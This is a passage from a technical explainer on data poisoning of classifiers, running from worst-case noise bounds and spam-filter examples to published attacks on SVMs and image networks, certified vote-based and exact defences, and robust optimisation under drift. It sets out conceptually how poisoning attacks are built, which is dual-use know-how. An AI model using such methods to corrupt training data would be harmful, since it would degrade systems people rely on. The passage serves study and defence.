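| Malicious noise | Deterministic | η/(1 − η) | 1.01% | 11.1% | 1/3 |
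| Malicious noise | Randomised | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.51% | 5.6% | 1/2 |
| Nasty noise | Deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% | 1/4 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | Randomised | 3η/2 | 1.5% | 15% | 1/3 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% | 1/2 |
| Label changes only, adversary picks the examples | Deterministic | 2η | 2% | 20% | 1/4 |
| Label changes only, adversary picks the examples | Randomised | η | 1% | 10% | 1/2 |

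Among deterministic hypotheses, empirical risk minimisation is optimal against all of these adversaries. Blanc proves that no single learner achieves the randomised optimum for both malicious noise and label changes, so a developer who wants the lowest error has to know which adversary to expect. A developer who doesn't know can use the learner for malicious noise, whose error is at most 3η/2 when the adversary changes only labels. This is better than any deterministic hypothesis can guarantee.

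Blanc and colleagues found a conversion from malicious to nasty noise that turns an error of ε into about ε(1 − η) + η, and asked whether randomised hypotheses could reduce the extra η. The 3η/2 limit shows that no general conversion can do better, because theirs gives exactly 3η/2 when ε = η/(2(1 − η)).

### Random label flips

The limits in the table come from adversaries who concentrate their corruption on one or two emails. If each label instead flips independently with probability η, a learner can reach any target error as long as η is below one half. Angluin and Laird showed this in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), and Diochnos gives a short proof.

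Suppose that a rule has a true error of e. It disagrees with a noisy label if the label is correct and the rule is wrong, or if the label has flipped and the rule is right. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

(1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

A rule's rate of disagreement with the noisy labels increases with its error e on clean mail, so the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels is also the best rule for clean mail. At a noise rate of η = 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40% of the labels and a rule with an error of 10% disagrees with 42%. The noise shrinks the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 2, but enough data will still reveal it.

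If the learner chooses among N rules, one of which is perfect, it is sufficient to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For the filter with 20 word rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this comes to about 10,400 emails at η = 0.1, 166,000 at η = 0.4 and 16.6 million at η = 0.49. Laird later found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The learner does not need to know η beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate among its rules approaches η as the sample grows.

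In the two-email example, random flips at a rate of 9.1% would leave about ten correctly labeled copies of v for every mislabeled one. At the same rate, the malicious adversary produces one false copy for every true one, because they turn examples of u into copies of v.

Diochnos shows that an adversary gains little if the examples it can corrupt are picked at random and it can only decide whether to flip each one's label. Empirical risk minimisation then needs no more data than it does when labels are flipped at random. On average, at most a share η of the copies of v have the wrong label, so most still have the true label. To keep the learner's error from becoming small, the adversary must be able either to choose which examples it relabels or to replace other emails with copies of v.

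### The time a learner needs

The best guaranteed errors assume the learner has enough computing time. Blanc's learners for malicious noise, for label changes and for nasty noise with an unknown input distribution are efficient given a fast procedure for empirical risk minimisation. The learner that uses a known input distribution to achieve error η under nasty noise searches possible hypotheses by brute force. Blanc leaves open whether a faster one exists.

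For many concept classes, a fast procedure for empirical risk minimisation is unlikely to exist. Diochnos presents a proof by Angluin and Laird that, for rules of the form "spam if the email contains every word on a list", finding the list that makes the fewest errors on a given sample is NP-hard. A fast method for finding it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. The proof turns a network of points and links into a set of training emails. The best list of words then corresponds to the smallest set of points that touches every link, which is known to be hard to find.

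Other classes are easy. If a rule depends only on how many of the listed words an email contains, the learner can group the emails by that number and take the majority label in each group. Bshouty and colleagues say in the conference version of their work on nasty noise that their general algorithm may not be efficient, but they show that a learner can learn a fairly wide family of concept classes efficiently.

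A general method also exists for malicious noise, although it tolerates much less corruption. Blanc and colleagues report a result by Kearns and Li that any efficient learner for clean data, using m examples, can be adapted to handle a noise rate on the order of (ln m)/m, which is about 0.7% for m = 1,000. At that rate, a sample of m examples is free of corruption with probability about 1/m. If the learner runs on many fresh samples, at least one is likely to be clean, and testing the resulting rules on further data can identify a good one. The conversion from malicious to nasty noise extends this method to adversaries who choose which examples to corrupt.

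### Worst cases and particular data sets

Each lower limit is for the worst case, in which the input distribution and the true concept both favor the adversary. The attack on v at η = 0.1 needs an email that makes up 20% of the mail and whose correct label is in doubt. The proof of the 3η/2 limit needs many rare emails that the concept class can label in any combination. For a class of VC dimension d, the error forced in that proof is 3η/2 minus a term on the order of 1/d, so the limit is weak for very simple classes.

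On a particular data set, the same adversary may do no damage. In the earlier example of the filter with 20 word rules, the "prize" rule makes no errors on the 1,000 clean emails and every other rule makes at least 300. If an adversary replaces any 149 emails, the "prize" rule makes at most 149 errors and every other rule still makes at least 151. The learner therefore still returns the "prize" rule, although the worst-case limit of 2η at this rate is 29.8%. By contrast, the spammer's attack with 201 "xq7" edits causes almost exactly the worst-case error of 40.2%.

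The large gap between the best rule and its rivals protects this filter at low corruption rates. A developer can't measure that gap reliably on data that may be poisoned. But if an adversary can replace at most k examples, each replacement can change a rule's error count by at most one. A rule that makes at least 2k + 1 fewer errors than every other rule on the collected data must therefore also have been the best on the clean data. The developer can check this without knowing which examples are false.

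The upper limits also depend on the assumption that one concept in the class labels all mail correctly. The proof for malicious noise relies on this assumption to show that the true concept's errors all fall on corrupted examples. Real spam filters rarely have a perfect rule available. If the best rule is already wrong on 5% of clean mail, other rules may be only slightly worse, and the adversary needs fewer false examples to make one of them look better.

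## What bounded attacks do to trained models, and what can be certified

The limits worked out so far apply to data that suit the attacker. To see how poisoning affects ordinary classifiers, researchers poison standard data sets and retrain models on them. Most of these experiments let the attacker either add a few examples, chosen almost freely, or alter every example, but only slightly. A guarantee against one of these attacks can provide no protection against the other.

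### A few examples, chosen almost freely

An attacker who adds examples has to solve an optimisation problem with two levels. The learner fits a model to the clean and poisoned data together, and the attacker looks for the poisoned data that make the fitted model do worst on clean data. Let S be the clean sample, S′ the added examples and b the number of additions allowed per clean example. The attacker's problem is to

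maximise L_P(h′) over S′, where h′ minimises the average loss on S ∪ S′ and |S′| ≤ b|S|.

The added examples affect the result only through training, so evaluating a candidate S′ requires training a model on it. For a realistic data set, there are too many candidates to search them all. Published attacks find good solutions without proving that they are the best, so a better attack might succeed where one of them fails.

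Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked support vector machines, linear classifiers that minimise the hinge loss. Before training, the learner used one of five tests to discard the 5% of each class that looked most unusual. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean training data (so η is about 0.029). An attack counted as a success only if it raised the error under all five tests. On the Enron collection of emails, where the attacker added 124 emails to 4,137, the error rose from 3% to 24%. It rose from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews and from 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures. The error hardly changed when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s.

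The tests for outliers failed partly because an attacker can place poisoned examples close together. A test that compares each example with its neighbours can then miss them, even if the whole group is far from the clean data. The indispensable test was a simple one that removes examples too far from the centre of their class. Koh and colleagues note that without any limit on distance, the attacker can change the model arbitrarily. In the hinge loss example, poisoned emails with x = 2,000 reversed a spam filter in this way.

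They also warn against relying on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits the influence of any single example, because a stronger penalty can make the learner more vulnerable. Under the hinge loss, a poisoned example stops influencing training once the model fits it. A heavily penalised model may never fit it, so the example continues to influence training.

The attack on Enron lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, much more than the share of poisoned data. By the earlier limit of η/(1 − η), adding three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones lowers accuracy by at most 3 points if the learner minimises mistakes and has plenty of data. The Enron classifier met neither condition, because it minimised the hinge loss and had fewer training emails than features (5,116).

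### Why some data sets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, call an attack effective only if it raises the error by more than the poisoned share of the data. They tested four leading attacks on linear classifiers with 3% added data and no defence beyond a requirement that the added examples be valid inputs. On any one data set, the four attacks mostly did about the same damage, but the damage varied greatly between data sets, which suggested that the data explained the variation.

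Three properties of the data mattered: how far apart the two classes are, how widely each class spreads, and how extreme a permitted example can be. All three are measured along the direction in which the clean classifier separates the classes. A short derivation shows why they matter.

The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so a model's error never exceeds its average loss. Write h_c for the model trained on clean data and Q for the distribution of the added examples. Leaving aside any penalty on the weights,

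err_P(h′) ≤ L_P(h′) + b·L_Q(h′) ≤ L_P(h_c) + b·L_Q(h_c).

The last step holds because training chooses h′ to minimise exactly this sum. Now let D be the gap between the highest and lowest scores that h_c gives to permitted examples, on the scale where an example needs a score of 1 on the correct side to have no loss. If the boundary of h_c passes through the permitted set, no permitted example has a loss above 1 + D, and therefore

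err_P(h′) ≤ L_P(h_c) + b(1 + D).

With a clean loss of 0.02 and b = 0.03, no attack can push the error above 11% if D = 2. If D = 20, the bound rises to 65%, which is too high to be useful. When classes are far apart and tightly grouped, the clean loss is small and the classifier can use small weights, which keeps D small.

The table gives Suya and colleagues' results for support vector machines. Adult is a set of census records, and "filtered Enron" leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean classifier's boundary. The second-to-last column divides the distance between the classes by their spread, and the last column divides it by the extent of the permitted examples.

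| Data set | Error before | Rise after adding 3% (points) | Distance ÷ spread | Distance ÷ permitted extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

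A model's error before the attack is a poor predictor of how much the attack will raise it. The attack raises error most on the filtered Enron data, where it was lowest to begin with, and very little on Adult, where it was highest. In the Enron data, a permitted email can be about a hundred times as extreme as the typical gap between spam and legitimate mail.

The evidence is a correlation across seven data sets, two of which are nearly the same, and Suya and colleagues do not claim to show causation. One of their checks gives mixed support. Removing outliers from Enron raised the last ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still increased the error to 28.8%, compared with 34.8% without this defence.

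Resistance also depends on the attacker's budget. According to Koh and colleagues, Steinhardt and colleagues proved in 2017 that attacks with a small budget could not do much harm to the classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s if it removed outliers in two particular ways. But an attack from the same work raised the error by 39 points with 30% added data.

### Neural networks

Early attacks did little to neural networks. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested several of them on the full set of handwritten digits, with 3% poisoned data added. The strongest earlier attack they tested lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional image classifier by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours to compute. Changing the labels of the added images had almost no effect. Earlier optimism about attacks came partly from experiments on small training sets. The damage from two older attacks shrank as the training set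 grew, even with the poisoned share held at 3%.

Lu and colleagues' own attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, lowered its accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. A year later, they instead started by damaging a trained model directly, changing its parameters, and then looked for poisoned data that would lead training to the damaged model. The added images kept their correct labels. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

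| Data and model | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% added | 2023 attack, 3% added | 10% added | 100% added | Damaged target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.7% | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 24.8 |

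The network lost 5.5 points of accuracy to one attack and 13.7 to the next at the same budget, so the smaller loss reflected the weakness of the first attack more than the robustness of the network. The 2023 figures may also understate the possible loss. They level off as the budget grows because the attack has a fixed target, and a more damaging target might reduce accuracy further.

Much of the damage at 3% also comes from images with values that no clean image has. When Lu and colleagues forced the added data into the range of the clean data, the loss fell from 23 to 11 points for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. A defence that discards examples with unusual gradients reduced the convolutional network's loss further, to 4.4 points.

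Lu and colleagues also calculated how much poison each target requires, from the condition that the gradients of the clean and poisoned data must cancel. For the targets in the table, the threshold is 0.98 to 1.15 poisoned examples per clean one for three of the models and 1.29 for ResNet-18, so about half the mixture or more would have to be poisoned. These figures come from the formula for two classes, which predicted the experiments best. The formula they proved for many classes gives thresholds about four times lower for digits and CIFAR-10, and eleven times lower for TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. With either formula, each threshold applies to one target model. An attack below it cannot reach that target but can still pull the model part of the way there, as the table's 3% and 10% columns show.

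### Damage to chosen inputs

The same threshold has since helped to explain why some images are easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks meant to make ResNet-18 put one particular test image into a particular wrong class. The attacker could alter only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, each by an amount too small to see, and could not change labels.

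Across 100 pictures of planes, each paired with nine wrong classes, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average. It worked in all eight trials for 59% of the 900 pairs, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17% of them.

Xu and colleagues found that they could predict much of this spread without running an attack. One predictor is how consistently a clean model gets the image right over many training runs. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on images that the model often got wrong, but the rate was as low as 47% for some wrong classes when the model was consistently right. For a finer prediction, they look for a small change to the clean model that makes it misclassify the image as intended, then calculate the threshold for reaching the changed model. They argue that an evaluation should report results for the hardest images, because an average makes the attack look stronger than it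 is. A defender has more reason to look at the easiest images, since an attacker who can choose the target will choose one of those.

An attacker can also target one group of inputs. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 examples to CIFAR-10's training data and caused an error of 74% on one cluster of similar images, while accuracy on the other images stayed about the same. Their attacker did not know the exact training data and did not need to alter any image at inference.

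### Every example, changed slightly

Another kind of attacker may alter the whole training set but must keep each change too small to notice. In the two-level problem, S′ then replaces the clean sample instead of joining it. To make images unlearnable, Huang, Ma and colleagues (*Unlearnable Examples*, 2021) changed each colour value in the CIFAR-10 training images by at most 8 steps out of 255 and kept all the labels. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images had about 20% accuracy on clean test images, compared with about 95% for one trained on the original images and 10% for guessing.

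The method makes the training images too easy to classify. Huang and colleagues chose changes that let a model reach a low training loss. A faint pattern that varies with the label, which researchers call a shortcut, is enough. Once the model has learned it, the loss is already low, so further training teaches the model little about what a cat or a ship looks like.

A rough calculation shows how an invisible pattern can outweigh a picture. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. We pick a random sign, plus or minus, for each position. In pictures of one class, we move every number by 0.03 in the direction of its sign, and in pictures of another class, we move it the other way. To read the pattern, we subtract 0.5 (mid-grey) from each number, multiply the result by that position's sign, and add everything up. The pattern contributes about 3,072 × 0.03 ≈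 92 to this total, positive for one class and negative for the other. The picture's own contributions mostly cancel because the signs are random. If its numbers are typically 0.25 away from mid-grey, they add up to only about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14 in either direction. The sign of the total therefore almost always matches the class. A clean image lacks the pattern, so the sign of its total is close to random.

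Under a bound on the share of corrupted examples, this attacker counts as unlimited, because they have changed all the data and η = 1. Total variation distance is no more informative, because nearly every altered image contains a pattern that clean images almost never contain. The distance between P and P′ is therefore close to 1, and the limit of 2τ on the extra loss exceeds 100%. But unlike an unlimited attacker, this one cannot replace a cat with a ship or give the cat a false label.

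These attacks also need to alter nearly all of the training data. If a fifth of the images stay clean, a model that relies on the added pattern keeps getting most of that fifth wrong, and it can reduce its loss on them only by learning from the pictures themselves. Lu and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' results as evidence that such attacks do noticeable harm only when a large share of the data is altered. Someone who alters their own photographs gets little protection if a developer can train on many other people's unaltered ones.

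### A guarantee against small movements

The right measure for this attacker is a Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far each example has moved. Like the definition that assigns a penalty to every change, it pairs draws from P with draws from P′. The version needed here takes the largest distance between paired draws, using the pairing that makes that distance as small as possible.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used it to prove a guarantee. Suppose the attacker moves each example from x to some x′ at a distance of at most r and keeps its label y. Define the worst-case error of h within radius r as

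R(h) = Pr[some z within r of x′ has h(z) ≠ y], with (x′, y) drawn from P′.

Then, for every hypothesis h,

err_P(h) ≤ R(h).

To prove it, take any clean example x that h mislabels. Its poisoned partner x′ is within r of x, so we can choose z = x as a point within r of x′ that h mislabels. Every mistake on a clean example therefore has a partner that counts towards R(h), so the probability that h mislabels a clean example is at most R(h). The proof assumes nothing about the learner, the shape of P or the attacker's knowledge.

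It also extends to attackers who break the limit occasionally. If a share ρ of the examples moved farther than r or changed their labels, those examples can add at most ρ to the clean error, and

err_P(h) ≤ R(h) + ρ.

In the ten-email example from the comparison of bounds, the attacker raised the percentage of capital letters by up to 10 points. After poisoning, the legitimate emails are at 15, 20, 25, 35, 45 and 55, and the spam is at 65, 75, 90 and 100. The learner chose a threshold of 60. If each email can move by up to 10 points, the legitimate email at 55 and the spam email at 65 can both cross the threshold, so the worst-case error R is 2 in 10, or 20%. On the clean emails, this threshold makes one mistake, an error of 10%. A threshold of 70 also has a worst-case error of 20%, and it misclassifies two of the ten clean emails. The guarantee can therefore match the actual error, but it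 often overstates it.

A learner can use the guarantee by minimising R(h) instead of the ordinary training error. Adversarial training is the standard way to attempt this, and it fits the model to the worst version of each example within radius r. Moving an altered image by r is enough to erase its faint pattern or replace it with another class's pattern. A model that relies on the pattern therefore has a very high worst-case error, so adversarial training steers the model towards features too large for the attacker to have forged. The developer has to train with a radius at least as large as the attacker's, but in practice doesn't know the attacker's radius.

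Adversarial training also makes the model give up genuine features that happen to be small. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, adversarially trained a large network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 8 steps out of 255. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, compared with 95% after ordinary training. Under the strongest attack they tried, its accuracy fell to about 46%. Even with clean training data, the guarantee's upper bound on this network's error would therefore have been at least about 54%, although its actual error on clean test images was about 13%. Adversarial training may well protect a model far more in practice than the theorem guarantees.

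### Certificates from a vote

The small-movement guarantee doesn't help against an attacker who adds a few arbitrary examples, because r would have to cover the whole input space. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives a certificate for this attacker that depends only on the number of poisoned examples, not their content. The developer divides the training data into disjoint parts, trains one model on each part and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each poisoned example falls in one part, so it can affect only one vote.

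Suppose 100 models vote on an email, 80 for "spam" and 20 for "legitimate". An attacker who adds one training example controls at most one model, and the most they can achieve is to switch its vote. That takes one vote from "spam" and gives one to "legitimate", so the lead of 60 falls by 2. After 29 additions the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the result stands. After 30 it could be 50 to 50. The email is therefore safe against any 29 added examples, however extreme. In general, if the winning label has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the certificate covers

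(v₁ − v₂ − 1)/2

additions, rounded down. Even a unanimous vote among 100 models gives a certificate for only 49.

Removing an example also affects only one model, so the certified number applies to any mixture of additions and removals. Replacing an example is a removal plus an addition and may affect two models, which reduces the certificate in our example to 14 replacements. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example. If the developer assigned emails to parts by their order in the file, inserting one email at the top would shift every later email into a different part and could affect all 100 models.

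Each certificate covers one input, but we can count the certified inputs to bound accuracy on a whole test set. If at least 80 of the 100 models give the correct label for each of 900 emails in a test set of 1,000, accuracy on that set cannot fall below 90%, whichever 29 training examples the attacker adds or removes. Unlike the result of an experiment with a known attack, this bound also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

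Like any bound on the number of examples, the certificate covers a smaller share of a larger data set. The developer can train more models to certify a larger number, but each then learns from less data. When Lu and colleagues tested this defence on handwritten digits, dividing the training images among 1,200 convolutional networks lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, and dividing them among 3,000 lowered it to 93.2%. Their own attack, with 0.8% added data, lowered the accuracy of a single undefended network by only 2.8 points, less than either division did. For logistic regression, the vote lowered accuracy by about 1 point and reduced the attack's damage from 8.3 points to 4.7.

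### Exact certificates

A vote certificate applies only when a developer trains many models and combines their votes. Certifying an ordinary training run requires working out how far any permitted change to the data could move the final model. Most methods for this track a range of possible parameter values through training and widen the range wherever the exact calculation is too hard. Their guarantees are valid, but the range can become so wide that it excludes nothing.

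In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues presented a method that avoids this widening. They write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test as one system of equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable for each training example that records whether the attacker has changed it. A mixed-integer programming solver, which handles problems that combine such variables with continuous ones, then searches for the most damaging permitted change. As it runs, it tracks the damage from the best attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the solver has the optimal attack and the exact certificate. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

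The experiments are tiny. Every model is a single linear layer, and each run had one hour.

- On 80 examples from the Iris data set of flower measurements, the attacker could replace 8 examples, or 10%, with anything in the permitted range. Training lasted only four passes through the data.
- On Halfmoons, 100 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, the attacker could flip labels. The solver proved optimality within the hour only for budgets of up to 5 flips.
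- On 320 medical records about diabetes, the attacker could shift 50 of the numerical labels by a limited amount. The optimal attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling down.

The Halfmoons result shows how quickly the problem grows. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose 6. The solver can rule out many combinations without trying them, but the bounds it uses to do this loosen as the budget grows.

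Exactness made a difference at this scale, where Sosnin and colleagues report that the earlier range-tracking methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. They attribute this to the data sets being smaller than the ones those methods were built for. The exact certificate holds only for one set of starting parameters and one order of the training examples, so a developer who retrained with a different random seed would need a new one.

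The vote therefore suits large data sets, and the exact method suits small ones. Deep Partition Aggregation needs enough data for every model to learn something, and if 100 models split the 80 Iris examples, at least 20 models would get none. The exact method can certify that data set against the replacement of a tenth of its examples, but its paper describes it as a proof of concept and says that exact certification is often intractable on larger problems.

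## Wrong training data and changed inference data need different defences

In every attack described so far, the adversary changed the training data but not the mail the filter met in use. It is also common for the mail to change while the training data stays the same. A filter trained on last year's genuine mail may do badly this year because people write about other things and spammers have new tricks. In both cases the model is trained on one distribution and used on another, but a remedy for one problem can make the other worse.

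### Before and after the model is chosen

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, write the path from data to use as a chain. If U is the distribution that the model meets at inference, the chain is

P → P′ → sample → U.

Contamination turns the clean distribution P into P′. The model is trained on a finite sample from P′ and then used on inputs from U. It can perform badly because the sample is too small, P′ differs from P, or U differs from P. Poisoning alone leaves U equal to P, while drift, a change in the data after training, leaves P′ equal to P.

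In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish contamination, which happens before the learner chooses a model, from drift, which happens afterwards.

The learner cannot always tell whether its training data was poisoned or the data in use has changed. In the "invoice" attack, 60% of the training messages with that word were spam, compared with 20% in use. The same figures could arise without an adversary if the training messages came from last year, during a wave of fake invoices that has since ended. In both cases, the filter would block messages with the word and be wrong on 4% of mail. The 2τ bound is also the same, because total variation distance is symmetric. But removing the 50 false messages from the poisoned collection would make it represent current mail correctly, while last year's collection has no false messages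 to remove and contains no sign that the wave will end.

Blanchet and colleagues conclude that a learner can be somewhat optimistic about contamination, because the adversary has already acted and the learner can try to recover the information about P that remains in the data. Drift has not happened yet, so the learner can only prepare for what might come. However, the adversary acts before the model is trained, not necessarily before the learning algorithm is chosen. In the worst-case guarantees of the earlier sections, the adversary knew the algorithm and chose the poison to suit it, so acting first limits the adversary less than it might seem to.

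### Ten losses

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for preparing for drift. The learner takes a set of distributions near the training data, called the ambiguity set, and chooses the model whose worst average loss over that set is lowest:

min over h of max over Q near P′ of L_Q(h).

Robust statistics deals with contamination by discounting points that look foreign to the rest. Blanchet and colleagues describe it with almost the same formula, but with a second minimum in place of the maximum:

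min over h of min over Q near P′ of L_Q(h).

The learner now looks for a model together with a corrected version of the data that the model fits well. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that this optimistic version reproduces many standard robust estimators, including the median. The terminology can be confusing because Huber coined "distributional robustness" in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers.

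Suppose there are ten training emails, only one of which is in Portuguese. Model A has a loss of 10 on the Portuguese email and 1 on each of the others. Model B has a loss of 2 on each of the ten. The ambiguity set contains every reweighting of the emails within total variation distance 0.1 of equal weights.

For model A, the worst reweighting moves a tenth of the total probability from the emails with a loss of 1 to the Portuguese one, which raises the average loss to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The most favourable reweighting removes the Portuguese email, which lowers the average to 1.

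| Method | Weight on the Portuguese email (model A) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10% | 1.9 | 2 | A |
| DRO | 20% | 2.8 | 2 | B |
| Robust statistics | 0% | 1 | 2 | A |

If the Portuguese email is genuine and such mail grows to 20% of the total, DRO is the right method. Model A then has a loss of 2.8 in use, although the robust method estimated it at 1. If the share stays at 10%, model A remains slightly better, and the developer who chose B has accepted a loss 0.1 higher to guard against growth that did not happen.

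If a spammer planted the email and real mail resembles the other nine, robust statistics is right to choose model A, which has a loss of 1 in use. DRO chooses model B, which has a loss of 2. Ordinary training also chooses A, but only narrowly. If B had a loss of 1.5, ordinary training would choose B too, and only robust statistics would still choose A.

The ten losses are the same in both cases, so we can't work out from them which method to use. We need to know where the tenth email came from.

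Other versions of DRO also give more weight to examples with large losses. Many of them use a smooth measure to limit how far the weights may differ from equal. Blanchet and colleagues report that, for small ambiguity sets of this kind, the worst-case loss is roughly the average loss plus a multiple of the loss's standard deviation. The standard deviation is 2.7 for model A and 0 for model B, so B has the lower worst-case loss once the multiple exceeds about 0.04. Researchers have deliberately used this effect so that training doesn't neglect minority groups on which the model performs badly. An attacker can exploit it, because a planted example with a large loss gets the same extra weight as a member of such a group.

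### Do methods for drift also stop poisoning?

Papernot and colleagues list different defences for poisoning and for attacks at inference. Against poisoning, they list robust statistics, penalties on complex models and a special holdout set for detecting attacks. They place methods that prepare a model for a changed distribution, such as adding adversarially altered inputs to the training data, under attacks at inference. Their list therefore only partly supports their suggestion that methods for distribution drift are an answer to poisoning.

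DRO does give a valid guarantee against poisoning if the ambiguity set is large enough to contain P. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let the set contain every distribution within distance τ of P′, and write W(h) for the worst average loss of h over the set. If h_D is the model that DRO chooses and h* is the best model under P, then

L_P(h_D) ≤ W(h_D) ≤ W(h*) ≤ L_P′(h*) + τ ≤ L_P(h*) + 2τ.

Ordinary training on P′ already had this guarantee, so DRO's pessimism doesn't improve on it in the worst case. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out that with an unlimited loss, the worst-case loss can be infinite if the set allows even a small share of arbitrary examples. If it is infinite for every model, DRO gives no basis for choosing between them.

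Another form of DRO moves the examples instead of reweighting them. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, Blanchet and colleagues report that the worst loss over all distributions within an average distance r of the data equals the ordinary average loss plus r times the size of the weights. The added term is a familiar penalty on large weights, and it can favour the attacker.

In the earlier hinge-loss example, one planted email in a thousand reversed the filter. The correct weight, w = 1, had an average loss of about 2, and the reversed weight, w = −1/2,000, had a loss of about 1. The penalty adds r to the first loss and only r/2,000 to the second, which widens the gap in the reversed filter's favour. The learner still chooses the reversed filter for any r up to 1, which is half the distance between spam (x = 1) and legitimate mail (x = −1). With a larger r, the learner sets w to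 0 and the filter flags nothing.

Adversarial training, which prepares a model for small changes to its inputs at inference, also works against an attacker who changes every training example slightly. A theorem by Tao and colleagues shows that it bounds the damage from such changes.

Other practices that help with drift make poisoning easier. Frequent retraining on recent messages helps a model keep up with changing mail, but it also gives an attacker a way to influence the model. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack by Kloft and colleagues on an anomaly detector that judged inputs by their distance from the average of a sliding window of recent data. The attacker inserted points into the window, which gradually moved the average and with it the boundary of what counted as normal. Conversely, a developer who discards unusual examples to keep poison out will also discard the first examples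 of any real change.

### Guarding against both

A developer may face poisoned data and drift together. Earlier work tried to cover both with one ambiguity set around the contaminated data, but Li and colleagues show that this fails a basic check. When the allowance for drift shrinks to zero, one such method averages losses over only the share 1 − η of the data where they are largest. With η = 0.1, it would drop one of the nine ordinary emails under model A and keep the Portuguese one.

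The paper's own formulation centres the ambiguity set on the clean distribution P, even though the learner sees only poisoned data. The poisoning follows the nasty-noise model with noise rate η, and the learner looks for weights w that minimise the worst average loss over distributions within an average distance r of P. The problem reduces to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) when η = 0 and to ordinary robust learning when r = 0.

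The method has three steps:

1. It rewrites the worst-case loss as the average loss on clean data plus a penalty on the weights. Drift now enters only through the penalty, which does not depend on the data.
2. It rearranges the average loss so that the training inputs enter the update of w only through a weighted average.
3. At each update, it estimates that average with a robust procedure that limits the influence of the poisoned examples.

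The guarantee requires a linear model whose loss is convex and changes by at most ζ when the model's score changes by 1. The hinge loss and logistic loss qualify, but squared error does not. The variance of the clean inputs must be at most σ² in every direction. The drift may move inputs but not change labels. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the labels arise.

Under these conditions, the worst-case loss of the resulting model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

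σζ‖w*‖√η,

where ‖w*‖ is the size of the best weights. The learner needs on the order of (d ln d)/η examples for d features. In the hinge-loss example, σ, ζ and ‖w*‖ are all about 1 and η is 0.001, so the excess is a constant times 0.03. The reversed filter has an excess of nearly 1 when r is small.

Because the guaranteed error bound depends on the square root of the corruption rate, a developer has to cut that rate to a quarter of its value to halve the bound. The algorithm also needs η, σ and the distance from the starting weights to the best ones as inputs, and a developer can't get any of these from a poisoned data set. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

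### What unlabelled mail can reveal

A developer usually has plenty of unlabelled mail from the filter's use. How much this mail helps against poisoning depends on what the adversary changed. Domain adaptation theory, which studies models trained on one distribution and used on another, makes this dependence precise.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error in use by three terms. In the notation used here,

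err_U(h) ≤ err_P′(h) + D + λ.

- The first term is the error of h on the training distribution, which the developer can measure.
- D compares the inputs. For any two rules in the class, take the probability that they disagree on an email from P′ and on an email from U. D is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all pairs of rules.
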